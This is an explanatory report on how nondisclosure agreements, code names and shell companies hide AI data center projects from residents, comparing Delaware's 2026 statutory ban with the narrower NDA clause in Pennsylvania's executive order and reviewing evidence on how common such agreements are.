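# State bans on secrecy around AI data center projects

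## What is a data center nondisclosure agreement, and what else keeps a project hidden?

A data center nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract in which a public official or a unit of government, such as a state agency, county or town, promises a company not to reveal specified information about a data center it may build. These contracts have become routine in the United States as companies look for sites for the computers that run artificial intelligence. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with a data center built, approved or proposed had an NDA, according to the AI Now Institute's *NDAs*. Residents tend to learn of these projects late, and sometimes aren't told who is behind them. In 2026, lawmakers in more than a dozen states tried to ban these agreements. Delaware's legislature passed a ban in June, and on August 18 Pennsylvania's governor barred state agencies from signing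 them. Most of the other bills stalled.

A data center is a building or campus of computers that stores and processes data. Websites, email and media streaming depend on data centers, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study for the Virginia legislature. AI data centers use the most electricity. The usual measure of a data center's size is the megawatt (MW), a rate of electricity use equal to a million watts. The International Energy Agency's *Understanding the energy-AI nexus* puts a conventional data center at about 10 to 25 MW and a large AI-focused one at 100 MW or more.

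A 100 MW site running at full power for a year would use 876 million kilowatt-hours. The average American home bought 10,791 kilowatt-hours in 2022, according to the federal Energy Information Administration's *How much electricity does an American home use?*, so the site would use as much as roughly 81,000 homes. The IEA's own figure is 100,000 households. The equivalent number of homes is lower on a hot day, when each home draws more power. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) equates a 300 MW project in Louisiana with about 200,000 homes on a summer day, or some 67,000 per 100 MW. A 100 MW site is no longer especially large. A campus proposed for Bessemer, Alabama, a city of 25,000 people, could draw up to 1,200 MW.

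### Who takes part in a deal

A data center's developer assembles the land, permits and power, often on behalf of the end user, the technology company that will run its computing there. They need a landowner willing to sell, an electric utility with spare capacity, and the cooperation of the city or county that controls zoning. A state agency or regional partnership that recruits employers is usually involved too.

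Rosemount, Minnesota, is an unusually complete example. *How Meta wanted*, by Kaszuba, reconstructs the project there from hundreds of documents that Public Record Media, a nonprofit that campaigns and litigates for open records, obtained from the public bodies and the utility. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, was both the builder and the end user. The University of Minnesota owned the land and sold 280 acres of it for $39.7 million. Xcel Energy was the utility. Rosemount's planning commission and city council had to approve the plans, and Meta wanted property tax relief from Dakota County. Kimley-Horn, an engineering and planning firm, represented Meta before all these officials and largely ran their meetings.

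NDAs can involve almost any of these parties. Madore (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability*, a policy guide for states, describes NDAs among developers, utilities and government officials. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, found that technology companies have also asked private land sellers to sign them.

### From first contact to public hearing

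Developers often ask officials to sign an NDA before describing the project. *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements* (Huangpu, 2026) reports that Craig High, a supervisor in Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, agreed to hear from Talen Energy about a rezoning and then learned that the meeting required an NDA. He refused, the meeting never took place, and he found out only months later that Talen was planning a data center. By contrast, when the developer Oppidan emailed North Mankato, Minnesota, to ask whether the city could sign an NDA, the city said yes five minutes later, according to Government Technology's *Minnesota Data Center Approvals Happening With Secrecy*. At this stage, the public doesn't know who the end user is, where the site is, or even that a developer is looking for one.

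In Rosemount this stage began in June 2021, when a Meta representative sent a draft NDA to an economic development executive at Xcel and asked him to have the city review it. The city administrator signed a revised version on July 1, 2022.

Next the developer finds out whether the site can get enough power and water. Rodgers Consulting's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026), a chart of the steps in Maryland, places the power agreement with the utility and a detailed study of the electrical load before the subdivision plan and the water and sewer analysis. If that order is typical, an estimate of the power demand exists well before residents have a plan to comment on. NDAs can cover this kind of information. The Minnesota Star Tribune (2025) reported that five city leaders in Farmington, Minnesota, signed one in October 2023 that covered discussions of service requirements and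 utility capacity, and that residents learned of the project more than six months later. According to Uphaus (2024), a student research team found that agreements around Fredericksburg, Virginia, often concealed a development's size and its energy and water demands, and sometimes the company's name.

Local officials also negotiate tax breaks in private. Officials in Sherburne County, Minnesota, were putting together a subsidy package for Google nearly three months before most Minnesotans knew of the company's interest, according to *After obtaining a non-disclosure agreement, Google comes to Minnesota* (Kaszuba). In Doña Ana County, New Mexico, county staff negotiated for months over Project Jupiter, a planned campus of data centers. The county released the proposed tax agreements on a Monday in September 2025 for a vote that Friday, according to *County releases Project Jupiter NDAs as pressure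 mounts* (Haussamen, 2025). One agreement would have exempted the developers from property taxes for 30 years in exchange for other payments, and some of the documents still had blank pages. When residents' groups and the city of Sunland Park asked for more time, the county attorney replied that the companies would go elsewhere, so a delay was "the same as voting 'no.'"

A rezoning or development plan has to concern a particular piece of land, so the site is usually the first detail to become public. The project's purpose can stay secret longer. Leaders in Hermantown, Minnesota, were privately discussing a large development by September 2024, but the city waited a year to tell the public that it was a data center. Government Technology reported that in the meantime Hermantown changed its land use plans, carried out a preliminary environmental review and turned away neighbors who asked whether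 a data center was coming.

A company can remain unnamed even at the hearing on its project. Rosemount's planning commission held a six-minute hearing in December 2022. The only speaker, a Kimley-Horn consultant, told the commissioners that the applicant was still confidential. City staff had already sent the commission's chair talking points about a Fortune 500 company and a "high-tech campus," and she wrote back to ask whether there was a map. The commission unanimously approved the master development plan. Meta's name became public in September 2023, nine months after the hearing and more than two years after the NDA talks began, because the university's regents had to vote on the land sale and their published agenda would list the price and the buyer's parent company.

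Officials who defend these agreements describe them as narrower. In Calvert County, Maryland, the NDAs cover only specific business details that companies share before they file an application, according to The BayNet's *In The Data Center Boom, Secrecy Poses The Greatest Threat*. That may well be true there, but it was not true in Rosemount, and in Hermantown the company's identity and the power and water figures were still secret when the project reached permitting, as Minnesota Reformer's *Want an AI data center in your city?* (2025) reported.

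A developer may not have an end user yet. In Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, the lawyer for a proposed 1.4-million-square-foot data center told supervisors that he was "not at liberty to disclose" the potential users. He also said that several companies were interested and that his side would partner with one of them after winning zoning approval, so it's possible that nobody knew yet who would occupy the buildings.

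### What a signed agreement contains

In 2023 Pima County, Arizona, signed an NDA with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing arm. The agreement covered Project Blue, a plan for up to ten data centers on 290 acres near Tucson. Arizona Luminaria's *Pima County NDA confirms Amazon is behind Project Blue data center* (2025) first reported the agreement after a public records request, and the Arizona Daily Star then reported its main clauses.

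Most of the agreement's secrecy comes from its definition of confidential information. The definition covers all nonpublic information about the company that is marked confidential or that "reasonably should be considered as confidential" given its nature or how the county received it. It expressly includes the existence of the relationship, and even of discussions about a possible one, so a county employee who confirmed that Amazon had called would be in breach. Officials must guess what else "reasonably" covers. Amazon's NDA with Pennsylvania's secretary of community and economic development contains the same phrase, and Melissa Melewsky, a lawyer for the state's newspaper association, told Huangpu that such vague language makes compliance difficult.

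Fort Bend County's *Nondisclosure Agreement* (2019), a blank form from a Texas county's meeting agenda, has a nearly identical definition and never mentions data centers, so the wording is neither new nor specific to them. In the form, the company is just "the Company," and its address for notices is to be provided "when the Company's identity has been revealed," so a government that signs may be promising confidentiality to a company it can't identify.

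Nondisclosure agreements differ in whom they bind, and officials sometimes get this wrong. Pima County's procurement director signed for the county, which also agreed to keep the end user's name from its own personnel unless the law required otherwise. In Doña Ana County, a commissioner believed the Project Jupiter NDAs covered her, but the county attorney said they did not, because the county manager could bind only himself and his staff. The five elected commissioners therefore had no duty of secrecy, but they also had no confidential information and first saw the tax agreements on the same day as the public. In Bessemer, the mayor, his chief of staff and the city attorney signed an agreement that restricts "the City of Bessemer" as a whole. A council member told Inside Climate News, in *Alabama Data Center Non-Disclosure Agreement Required City Officials to Destroy Records*, that he was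 "totally shocked" anyone had signed it.

The Pima agreement was to last five years or until the project was completed, whichever came first. The length is negotiable, as Rosemount showed when Meta's side also asked for five years and the city insisted on two. The Fort Bend form runs for three years and then renews automatically, and the duty of secrecy lasts for five years after either party ends the agreement.

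Another clause let Pima County release confidential information to comply with the open records law, but only after giving Amazon ten days' notice so that the company could ask a court to block the release. Murphy, writing for the trade publication Arizona Builder's Exchange, described a man who encountered this sort of clause when he asked Pima County for records on a development. He learned that the company had ten days to produce a court order.

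To enforce the Fort Bend form, the company may ask a judge for an injunction, an order to stop the disclosure. It may also demand that the government return or destroy everything containing confidential information, including summaries. Bessemer's officials accepted a similar duty, which covers even copies of their own notes. The city did not answer when reporters asked whether anyone had destroyed records under the agreement.

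### Code names, shell companies and closed meetings

A company can hide a lot about a project without a nondisclosure agreement. The simplest way is to use a code name. The Rosemount project was called the "Bigfoot Project," the Hermantown project was "Project Loon," and the Louisiana project went by "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel." Officials can use a code name in emails and planning documents that outsiders may later read. Code names can also confuse insiders. An official at a technical college next to the Rosemount site apologized for not realizing that "Bigfoot" was the project he had been dealing with.

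A shell company can keep its owner's name off legal papers. Its own name reveals nothing about the owner, and it signs contracts or files applications in the owner's place. Meta used one called Jimnist LLC in Rosemount, and its representative corresponded with the university under the name "Ken Confidential." A real business can also act for an unnamed company. Hermantown dealt with Mortenson, a construction firm acting for what the city would describe only as a Fortune 50 company. Companies don't always use NDAs and shell companies together. Microsoft signed an NDA with the city of Becker, Minnesota, and then bought land there under its own name.

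Layers of companies also allow carefully worded denials. After the Pima County agreement became public, Beale Infrastructure, the developer of Project Blue, said there was "no company behind Project Blue other than Beale Infrastructure." It also said it had no agreement with Amazon. Two county memos from 2023, however, had named Amazon Web Services as the end user. The statements and the memos can all be accurate if Amazon was a prospective tenant that had not yet committed, but they would have given residents little help in working out who was coming.

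Meetings are harder to close, because state open-meetings laws generally require a governing body to do its business in public. These laws apply when a quorum gathers, meaning enough members to make a decision. In Doña Ana County a quorum is three of the five commissioners, so the law doesn't cover talks among staff and developers if no more than two commissioners attend. The commissioners could have voted publicly to send two members to the talks, but did not. When they met to vote in September 2025, they went into a closed session before authorizing $165 billion in bonds for the project, according to a court filing from the New Mexico Foundation for Open Government. A lawsuit alleges that the closed session was unlawful.

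Officials' silence may hide a project as much as any of these devices. Hermantown's economic development director has said the city gives every developer the same confidentiality, with or without an NDA. Farmington's administrator said it is "not uncommon" to keep quiet about a project until an application arrives.

### What public records law can still reach

Every state has a public records law, which gives people the right to see government documents, subject to listed exemptions. A county normally cannot sign that right away, because it comes from the legislature and belongs to the person asking. Area Development's *Nondisclosure Agreements Best Practices When Negotiating Incentives* (2020), an article in a trade magazine for companies choosing sites, warned that records laws often require openness even where a company wants confidentiality. Some agreements explicitly require compliance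 with these laws. Rosemount's NDA required the city to answer requests under Minnesota's records law, and Doña Ana County's attorney rewrote the developers' draft so that the county "must" comply with New Mexico's.

The exemptions still allow some secrecy. The most important is the trade-secret exemption, which lets a public body withhold commercially valuable confidential information, but it is narrower than the typical NDA. In Kaszuba's reading, neither a company's identity nor the existence of a project can pass Minnesota's multi-part test, although Rosemount had promised to keep both secret. That is an advocacy group's view, but it is hard to see how a company's name could be a trade secret in the ordinary sense.

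Virginia's broader exemption covers certain economic development records containing proprietary information that a company supplied under a promise of confidentiality. An NDA is such a promise, so signing one can help bring a document within the exemption. One Virginia county, on a lawyer's advice, used the exemption to withhold the NDAs themselves until its elected board ordered their release, according to The Franklin News-Post.

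Even where the law favors disclosure, an NDA can slow it. New Mexico State University agreed to give one of the Project Jupiter developers "reasonable aid and assistance" if the company chose to fight a release of its records. Bessemer withheld its NDA for months and released it after environmental groups threatened to sue. Residents also can't easily request records about a project when its existence is kept secret.

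A records request covers only documents, and officials learn much of what they know in conversation. Larry Padora, who chairs the county commissioners in Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, signed an NDA after the county's lawyer told him and the company that it was pointless because state law would make it public. The one confidential fact he learned at the meeting was that Amazon was the end user. He says the agreement did not change how he dealt with constituents, but he kept Amazon's name to himself until after the announcement.

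High, the supervisor who refused to sign, thinks an official who does sign "can get sued on either side," by the company for talking or by the public for staying silent. In Pima County, the county administrator accidentally revealed Amazon's name in July 2025, two years into the five-year promise, by giving a reporter the wrong memo.

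## What did Delaware and Pennsylvania prohibit in the summer of 2026?

Delaware's new law forbids state agencies, counties and municipalities from signing NDAs that hide data centers of 100 MW or more from the public. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, barred the agencies under his control from using NDAs for data center projects of any size, but the state's counties and townships can still sign them. *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success* (Miller, 2026) reported on August 21 that lawmakers in more than a dozen states had introduced bills to ban this secrecy and that only Delaware's had cleared a legislature. News coverage in late August 2026 therefore overstated the trend when it gave the impression that states in general were starting to pass bans. No state had such a law that spring, when the AI Now Institute's *Ban Nondisclosure Agreements (NDAs)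 in Economic Development*, a page urging states to pass these bans, listed bills in New York, Michigan, Indiana and Illinois and noted that none had passed.

Pennsylvania's measure is an executive order, which binds the agencies under the governor's control and needs no vote of the legislature. Other governors were acting on data centers around the same time, which may have made the trend toward secrecy bans look bigger than it was. McClure, Jones and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, placed Governor Shapiro's order in a "wave of gubernatorial action" that included New York, Louisiana, Nebraska and Texas, but that wave covered data center development as a whole.

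### Delaware Senate Bill 312

The bill passed both chambers in just over six weeks. According to *DE SB312* (2026), a page on the state legislation tracker LegiScan, it reached the Senate on May 11 and passed there 20 to 0 on June 11. The House passed it 37 to 3 on June 24. One member was absent for each vote. In committee, five senators reported the bill with a favorable recommendation, while four representatives reported it "on its merits," which sends a bill to the floor without endorsing it.

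LegiScan classes the bill's sponsorship as broadly bipartisan, but the lead sponsor is unclear. WBOC, a television station that covers Delaware, named her as "Stephanie Hansen Poore," though no senator has that name. Bouthier (2026), in *Slate of energy bills get Governor Meyer's signature*, identifies Stephanie Hansen as a Democrat from Middletown, and Spotlight Delaware lists Nicole Poore as a Democrat from South New Castle. WBOC probably combined two names from the list of sponsors, so one of the two senators likely led the bill and the other signed on.

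The law amends the parts of the Delaware Code that govern counties (Title 9), municipalities (Title 22) and the state government (Title 29). WBOC found similar language for each level of government. LegiScan lists no amendments between the bill's introduction and final passage, so WBOC's account from May should still describe what the legislature passed.

Delaware's ban covers both state and local governments, which matters because a data center deal usually involves more than one level of government. If the ban covered only one level, either the local zoning body or the state's recruiters could still promise secrecy. The developer, the end user, the electric utility and the landowner are private parties and can still sign NDAs with one another.

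According to WBOC, the law defines a data center as a facility used primarily for storing, managing, processing or transmitting digital data with equipment such as servers, graphics processing units, routers and switches. It defines a "large-scale" data center as one that uses, or is capable of using, 100 MW of electricity or more. Because capacity counts, a company can't avoid the law by running a large site at half power or opening it in stages. A campus built to draw 300 MW is covered even if its first buildings use 40 MW.

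The threshold is still high. Conventional data centers of 10 to 25 MW fall far below it, and a fairly large AI facility of 90 MW would also fall below it. Delaware lawmakers set lower thresholds in other bills that session. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 276* (2026), signed on June 10, lets electric cooperatives refuse to supply large users whose projected demand exceeds 50 MW. Senate Bill 205, which never reached a floor vote, would have required a state certificate for any business using 30 MW or more. A Delaware county can therefore still agree by contract to keep a 60 MW data center secret, even though a cooperative could refuse to supply it.

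The official synopsis of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Bill 312* (2026) justifies the ban on the grounds that large data centers can pose significant challenges for the communities around them, and that an NDA denies residents the chance to understand a project and respond to it. The synopsis also extends the ban to "potential or actual" development. Without the word "potential," a company could have argued that there was no data center to disclose until it had committed to a site, and by then most of the private negotiation described in the previous section would be over.

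An agreement that breaks Delaware's law is "void and unenforceable," according to WBOC. A company could not use it to get an injunction against an official who talked, or to recover damages afterward. An agreement like the one in Bessemer, Alabama, would be void in Delaware.

An official who signs before learning what the project is can't know whether the site will exceed 100 MW. If the law had only fined officials who signed, many could have pleaded ignorance. Voiding the agreement also avoids this problem, because whether it is void should depend on the project itself. A county that learns in month five that the "confidential industrial user" wants 400 MW would no longer be bound, whatever it believed when it signed.

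Neither the synopsis nor WBOC's account mentions a fine or any other penalty for the official or the company. At worst, a company that asks for an NDA gets one with no legal force. An official who has signed one might still keep quiet, out of courtesy or because nobody has explained that it isn't binding.

As the two accounts describe it, the law removes a contractual reason for silence but does not require public bodies or companies to report or publish specified facts about a project. A town can still decline to mention a project until someone asks, and neither account describes any change to the trade-secret exemption in the state's public records law. The law helps officials who want to talk and residents who request records, because a company can no longer invoke an NDA against either.

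The law's effect on agreements that Delaware officials signed before it is less clear. The synopsis prohibits "entering into" NDAs, which suggests that the ban applies to new ones. WBOC describes the law as voiding any NDA that blocks disclosure about these projects, which could include old ones. A company with an older agreement would probably cite the US Constitution against the broader reading, because it limits states' power to impair existing contracts.

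Governor Matt Meyer signed SB 312 between June 24 and September 16. *Legislative Advocacy* (2026), a Delaware advocacy group's list of bills updated on September 16, marks it "Signed by the Governor" without giving a date. The Delaware Governor's Office lists signed and vetoed bills in its numbered *Legislative Advisories*, but SB 312 is not in the notices of July 15, July 28, August 19 or September 4, or in *Legislative Advisories #49* (2026), from July 21.

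Meyer signed a package of energy bills at a well-publicized event on August 26, but this does not settle when the secrecy ban became law. The Delaware Governor's Office's *Governor Matt Meyer Signs Energy Consumer Protection Legislation* (2026) quotes him on infrastructure costs, the power grid and utility rates, with no mention of secrecy. Bouthier calls the event a ceremonial signing, and governors often hold those after a bill has become law.

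Delaware acts take effect when the governor signs them unless the text specifies another date. Neither the synopsis of SB 312 nor WBOC's report indicates another date. If the text doesn't specify one, the ban has been in force since Meyer signed it.

### One sentence in Pennsylvania's order

Shapiro signed his order on August 18. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Executive Order 2026-05* (2026) is eight pages long and mostly covers electricity costs and environmental permits. Its NDA ban is a single sentence, which makes it "impermissible" for any agency that answers to Shapiro to use an NDA in connection with a data center project. The order doesn't define any of these terms.

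The order's NDA clause has no size threshold, so a state agency may not use an NDA even for a 5 MW facility. The 25 MW figure that appears in most accounts of the order is the size at which the new permit rules apply, and those rules are in a separate part of the document. Power Magazine's *Shapiro Sets Binding GRID Requirements in Pennsylvania, Targets Data Center Power Costs* (2026) attaches the figure only to what it calls the order's central permitting provisions.

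The clause does bind the agency most likely to want an NDA. Pennsylvania's Department of Community and Economic Development recruits employers, and its secretary, who had signed an NDA with Amazon, may not sign another for a data center. It is unclear whether the order affects the existing agreement. The order prohibits the "use" of NDAs, which is broader than signing them, and an agency that invoked an old NDA to refuse a question would arguably be using it. But the order must be carried out within existing law, and it contains no language voiding contracts.

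The clause does not cover local officials. Craig High, the township supervisor who refused to sign an NDA, could be asked to sign one again, and Larry Padora, the county commissioner who did sign one, could lawfully sign another. The clause also appears not to cover the state's Public Utility Commission, which regulates electric utilities. The order directs the governor's energy counsel to "advocate" for new rules before the commission, which suggests that Shapiro cannot instruct the commission directly.

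Pennsylvania's ban applies only to agencies under the governor's jurisdiction, so a developer can still ask a township for an NDA, or sign one with a utility or a landowner. w.media's *Pennsylvania governor targets predatory AI data center developers in executive order* incorrectly reported that developers "will no longer be allowed to make use of nondisclosure agreements." The mistake probably comes from the state's own announcement. The Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Demanding Data Center Developers Comply* (2026) describes the order as prohibiting NDAs "for data center projects" and omits the limit to state agencies. MeriTalk SLG (2026), a news service covering state and local government technology, reported the limit correctly.

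The clause carries no penalty, though Shapiro can discipline or dismiss an appointee who ignores it, as he could with any other instruction. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the state, its agencies or its employees. Someone who discovered a forbidden NDA could use it to embarrass the governor but could not sue under the order to have it struck down. In Delaware, the same person could at least argue in court that the agreement was void.

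### Transparency through permits

The rest of the order may do more than the NDA clause to make projects public, because it applies to developers. It builds on the Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development requirements, or GRID, a set of standards covering energy costs, transparency, jobs and the environment. The transparency standards require developers to write a detailed community outreach plan that includes notice to affected local governments, public meetings, and consultation early enough for residents to influence major design decisions.

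Those commitments, as the governor's office summarizes them, do not include a promise to forgo NDAs, but an NDA would be awkward to combine with them. A developer that must consult residents on a building's design can hardly insist that the building's existence is confidential, though it might try to withhold the end user's name or some technical details.

A developer planning a data center above 25 MW takes on these duties by signing a legally enforceable consent order and agreement with the state's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP). The agreement carries penalties for broken commitments. The developer first notifies DEP of the project and of its intent to meet GRID. It then attends a meeting to list the permits it will need and say when it will get local approval. It signs the agreement before submitting any new application. Once the agreement is signed, DEP must notify the municipality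 where the data center would go.

Because of the notice, a developer on this path cannot get far with state regulators without the local government knowing about the project. But the notice goes to the local government, not to residents, and officials in places like Hermantown, Minnesota, knew about their data center for a year before they told anyone. Informing residents therefore depends on the outreach plan.

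In return, the developer gets a faster review. DEP examines the developer's applications as they arrive and can issue each permit as it is ready. The GRID terms become conditions of the permits where the law allows. DLA Piper's *Pennsylvania executive order establishes state compliance framework* (2026) describes the effect as turning voluntary standards into "functional permitting conditions," though a developer can still refuse the terms.

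A developer that refuses to make the GRID commitment can still apply for permits, but DEP will not start reviewing its applications until the developer has every local approval and any authorization it needs to withdraw water or discharge wastewater. DEP then issues no permits until it has reviewed all of the developer's applications. The developer also loses access to two state programs, one that refunds application fees when an agency misses its deadline and another that commits DEP to a timetable. The governor's office wrote in its release announcing the order that DEP would review applications "only if" developers had made the GRID commitment, but the same release also describes this slower path for those who haven't.

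Some developers may find the slow path worth taking. According to *Pennsylvania tightens permitting rules for large data centers*, a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a developer that signs a GRID agreement must secure enough power for its facility's full peak demand and pay all the grid costs its project causes. It must also buy a rising share of clean energy from within Pennsylvania, starting at 10% and reaching 32% by 2035. A company that rejects the agreement as too expensive avoids its outreach plan as well as its energy rules. But the company would also lose access to a tax break, because the order directs the Department of Revenue to require GRID compliance from new applicants for the state's sales tax exemption on data center equipment, which 14 existing or planned locations already hold.

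On either path, the developer of a project above 25 MW cannot get a DEP permit until it has shown that the project fits the local comprehensive plan and has all its local zoning and subdivision approvals. Previously, the state could issue permits first. DEP may review a GRID developer's applications in the meantime, but it cannot issue the permits. Columbia Gorge News (2026) described the rule as giving communities "veto power."

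The rule limits secrecy by putting a large project through local approval before the state permits it, which produces applications and votes that residents can see. Residents may still not learn who is behind the project. Rosemount's planning commission approved Meta's development plan without hearing the company's name. The Pennsylvania order's preamble describes most of the state's proposals as speculative, "with no identified end user," so there may be no name to disclose.

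Shapiro's 2026 order also removes every data center from the PA Permit Fast Track Program, which he had created by executive order in 2024 to speed up selected projects. Future data centers are ineligible too, and there is no exception for GRID projects. The faster DEP review for GRID developers is a separate arrangement. Two law firms' summaries could mislead developers about this. McClure and colleagues wrote that only GRID-certified projects may participate in the program from now on, and Barnes & Thornburg list the program among the things a developer loses by refusing GRID.

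### A public map and annual reports

The order creates two disclosure duties that apply whether or not a developer signs a GRID agreement. DEP must maintain a public map with current permit information on all proposed data center projects known to it or to the Department of Revenue. The map was online by the day Shapiro signed the order. It covers projects of any size and lets residents find a project without knowing its code name or which office to ask.

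The governor's office describes the map as showing projects that have "engaged with DEP," which would leave out dozens of reported proposals. The office counted more than 100 proposed projects in public databases, but the developers of only 58 had discussed permits with DEP, even informally. The order's phrase, "known to DEP or DOR," is broader and could cover a project that DEP has only read about. Neither version mentions projects known only to the Department of Community and Economic Development. A company's first conversations with the state's recruiters, the stage at which Amazon got its NDA, can therefore stay off the map until the company contacts DEP or DOR.

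Data centers already in operation must report to DEP by July 1, 2027, and every year after that. The reports must include monthly electricity use by source, monthly natural gas use, and monthly water use with the highest single-day demand. Operators must also forecast the next year's energy and water demand, identify any public water system that supplies them, and describe their agreements with it. Residents could learn a lot about how a data center would affect local wells from a few years of these figures for a similar building.

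Each report must name the parent company of whoever manages the facility "or utilizes at least 50%" of its capacity. The second category describes end users such as Amazon or Meta, and it seems aimed at the shell companies that hide them. But because of the word "or," a developer that runs a building and leases all of it to a technology company might argue that naming its own parent is enough. Operators must submit the reports, but the order does not direct DEP to publish them, so a resident may need to file a records request to see one.

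The reporting requirement comes from a statute, the state's Fiscal Code, and the order directs DEP to notify operators of it. A later governor could stop the notices but could not repeal the requirement. However, the requirement applies only once a data center is running, long after the zoning hearing where the figures would have been most useful.

### Why Shapiro changed course

Until 2026, Shapiro's administration had mostly helped data centers come to Pennsylvania. It placed data center projects in the fast-track program, and its secretary for economic development accepted Amazon's secrecy terms. Shapiro announced GRID in his budget address on February 3. The full standards followed on May 27, with a 12-page planning guide to help municipalities handle proposals, according to PA Environment Daily's *Gov. Shapiro Releases Full Governor's Responsible Infrastructure Development Standards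 (GRID)* (2026). Certification was voluntary at that point, but Shapiro replaced the voluntary system with the current rules less than three months later.

Shapiro says residents persuaded him. In May he visited Archbald, a borough facing several data center proposals, and heard from people worried about them. *ICYMI Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order on Data Centers* (2026), a press roundup from the Pennsylvania Governor's Office, includes an NBC News report that he repeatedly credited such conversations and said the feedback "has shaped my perspective on this."

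Electricity prices were another reason for his order. Pennsylvania belongs to PJM, a regional power grid whose operator holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. Utilities pass the cost on to their customers. The order cites a finding by PJM's independent market monitor that data centers accounted for $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the costs in the last four auctions. Seven large AI companies had signed a pledge to pay for their own power, but the order's preamble notes that the pledge is not binding.

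He also blamed the state Senate. The House had passed bills to write GRID into law, but the Senate's Republican majority did not take them up. Columbia Gorge News reported that the majority leader had indicated he did not intend to hold a vote, and quoted Shapiro as saying he had "no other option." Shapiro therefore used an order, and the NDA ban is narrow because he could only instruct the agencies that answer to him. A bill could have banned local NDAs, as Delaware's did.

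The preamble cites energy costs, pollution, water and speculative projects as problems. It does not mention NDAs, and transparency appears only as one of GRID's four areas. The NDA clause looks like a small addition to an order about utility bills and local consent, which may be why the drafters gave it one sentence and no means of enforcement.

The reactions that the governor's office chose to publish were favorable. The head of the state association of township supervisors praised the order's deference to local decisions. The closest thing to criticism came from Dawone Robinson of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, who called the order "a strong start" and added that there was "more to do." Shapiro seems to agree, since he continued to ask the legislature for comprehensive standards after signing. On secrecy, a statute is most needed at the local level, because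 townships and counties remain free to sign NDAs and the order has made their zoning power decisive.

DEP is already applying the permit rules. It had a template for the consent agreements ready when the order came out, and in September it was giving presentations on the new process. *DEP Update* (Robinson, 2026), the slides from one of those presentations, specifies that the order covers permits submitted after August 18 for data centers over 25 MW, but not related infrastructure that isn't itself a data center. The slides also list "No non-disclosure agreements" without mentioning that this applies only to state agencies. A township official in the audience could easily have concluded that the ban covered townships too.

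The table compares Delaware's law with the NDA clause of Pennsylvania's order.

| | Delaware Senate Bill 312 | Pennsylvania Executive Order 2026-05, NDA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | State agencies, counties and municipalities | Agencies under the governor's jurisdiction |
| Which projects are covered | Potential or actual data centers that use, or could use, 100 MW or more | Data center projects of any size |
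| Sanction | The agreement is void and unenforceable; no fine reported | None stated; the governor can discipline appointees |
| How it could be undone | A new act of the legislature | The governor, or a successor, can amend or rescind it at any time |

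## How common is the secrecy, and what has it hidden?

NDAs are probably normal for large data center projects across the United States, though the best evidence comes from one state. Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington in Virginia, and Viktor Newby, a student there, sent public records requests to every Virginia locality with an existing or proposed data center (University of Mary Washington, *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*). Of the 31 localities, 25 had at least one NDA with a data center company. Bonds and Newby published the result in the Virginia Mercury, a news site, on April 30, 2025 (AI Now Institute, *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Economic Development*).

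### How the Virginia researchers counted

The study grew out of a smaller one. In 2024 Newby and another student, Victoria Gallaway, couldn't find basic facts about the data centers planned around Fredericksburg, such as their energy use and cooling systems. A newspaper story about NDAs in another Virginia county gave them the idea of requesting the agreements. By October 2024 the city of Fredericksburg and five counties had sent copies. Uphaus (2024) reported in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* that Spotsylvania County was still working on its response and King George County had been "largely unresponsive."

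The students seem to have counted any NDA with a company that develops data centers, whether or not the agreement mentioned a data center. This is a problem with Amazon because it also builds warehouses, and the team acknowledged that some of its agreements might concern distribution centers. Fredericksburg's only NDA was a 2018 agreement with Amazon for a project that apparently never happened. But Stafford, Caroline and Culpeper counties also had agreements with specialist data center companies, and one that Stafford signed in 2023 states that the parties want to "attract data centers." If every Amazon agreement were for a warehouse, Fredericksburg would be the only one of these four localities to drop out of the count.

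Bonds told Kainz that the count is probably too low, because a locality may define its public records in a way that excludes the NDA. The locality could then answer a records request without mentioning the agreement.

Bonds and Newby counted localities, but some news reports have misstated the unit. Michigan Public described the figure as 25 of 31 data center projects, and Kainz gives the right unit in one passage but refers to 31 "deals" in another. A county with twenty data centers and one NDA counts the same as a county with one of each, so the study does not show that 81% of Virginia's data centers involved an NDA. The share of projects could be higher or lower. The figure also does not measure how much an agreement hid, since Fredericksburg's NDA for an abandoned project counts as much as one that kept a huge campus secret until the vote.

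Virginia may also not be representative of other states. Loudoun County has the densest concentration of data centers in the world, and JLARC estimated that the industry adds 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion a year to the state's economy. Virginia localities can collect substantial tax revenue from data centers, so officials have a strong reason to accept a company's terms. They also have a legal reason, since an NDA can help them withhold a company's documents under Virginia's records law. An NDA is less useful to a developer in a state without that rule. But a poor rural county that has never hosted a data center may find it harder to refuse one, so it isn't clear whether the rate elsewhere should be lower.

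### Counts from other states

Kainz's own reporting covers a wider area than the Virginia study but is less systematic. NBC News reviewed more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states and found that in a majority of them, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. Five elected officials in different counties said their agreements barred them from sharing information with constituents. Reporters tend to hear about projects that residents are already angry about, and those may be more secretive than average.

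In Pennsylvania, Huangpu and colleagues at Spotlight PA, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained at least eight data center NDAs through records requests. Township supervisors, county commissioners and a member of the governor's cabinet had signed them, with companies including Amazon Web Services, Vantage and Quality Technology Services. This count doesn't show what share of the state's more than 100 proposed projects involve an NDA. There may be NDAs the newsroom didn't find, one project can have several, and a request to a public body would not turn up an agreement between a developer and a landowner.

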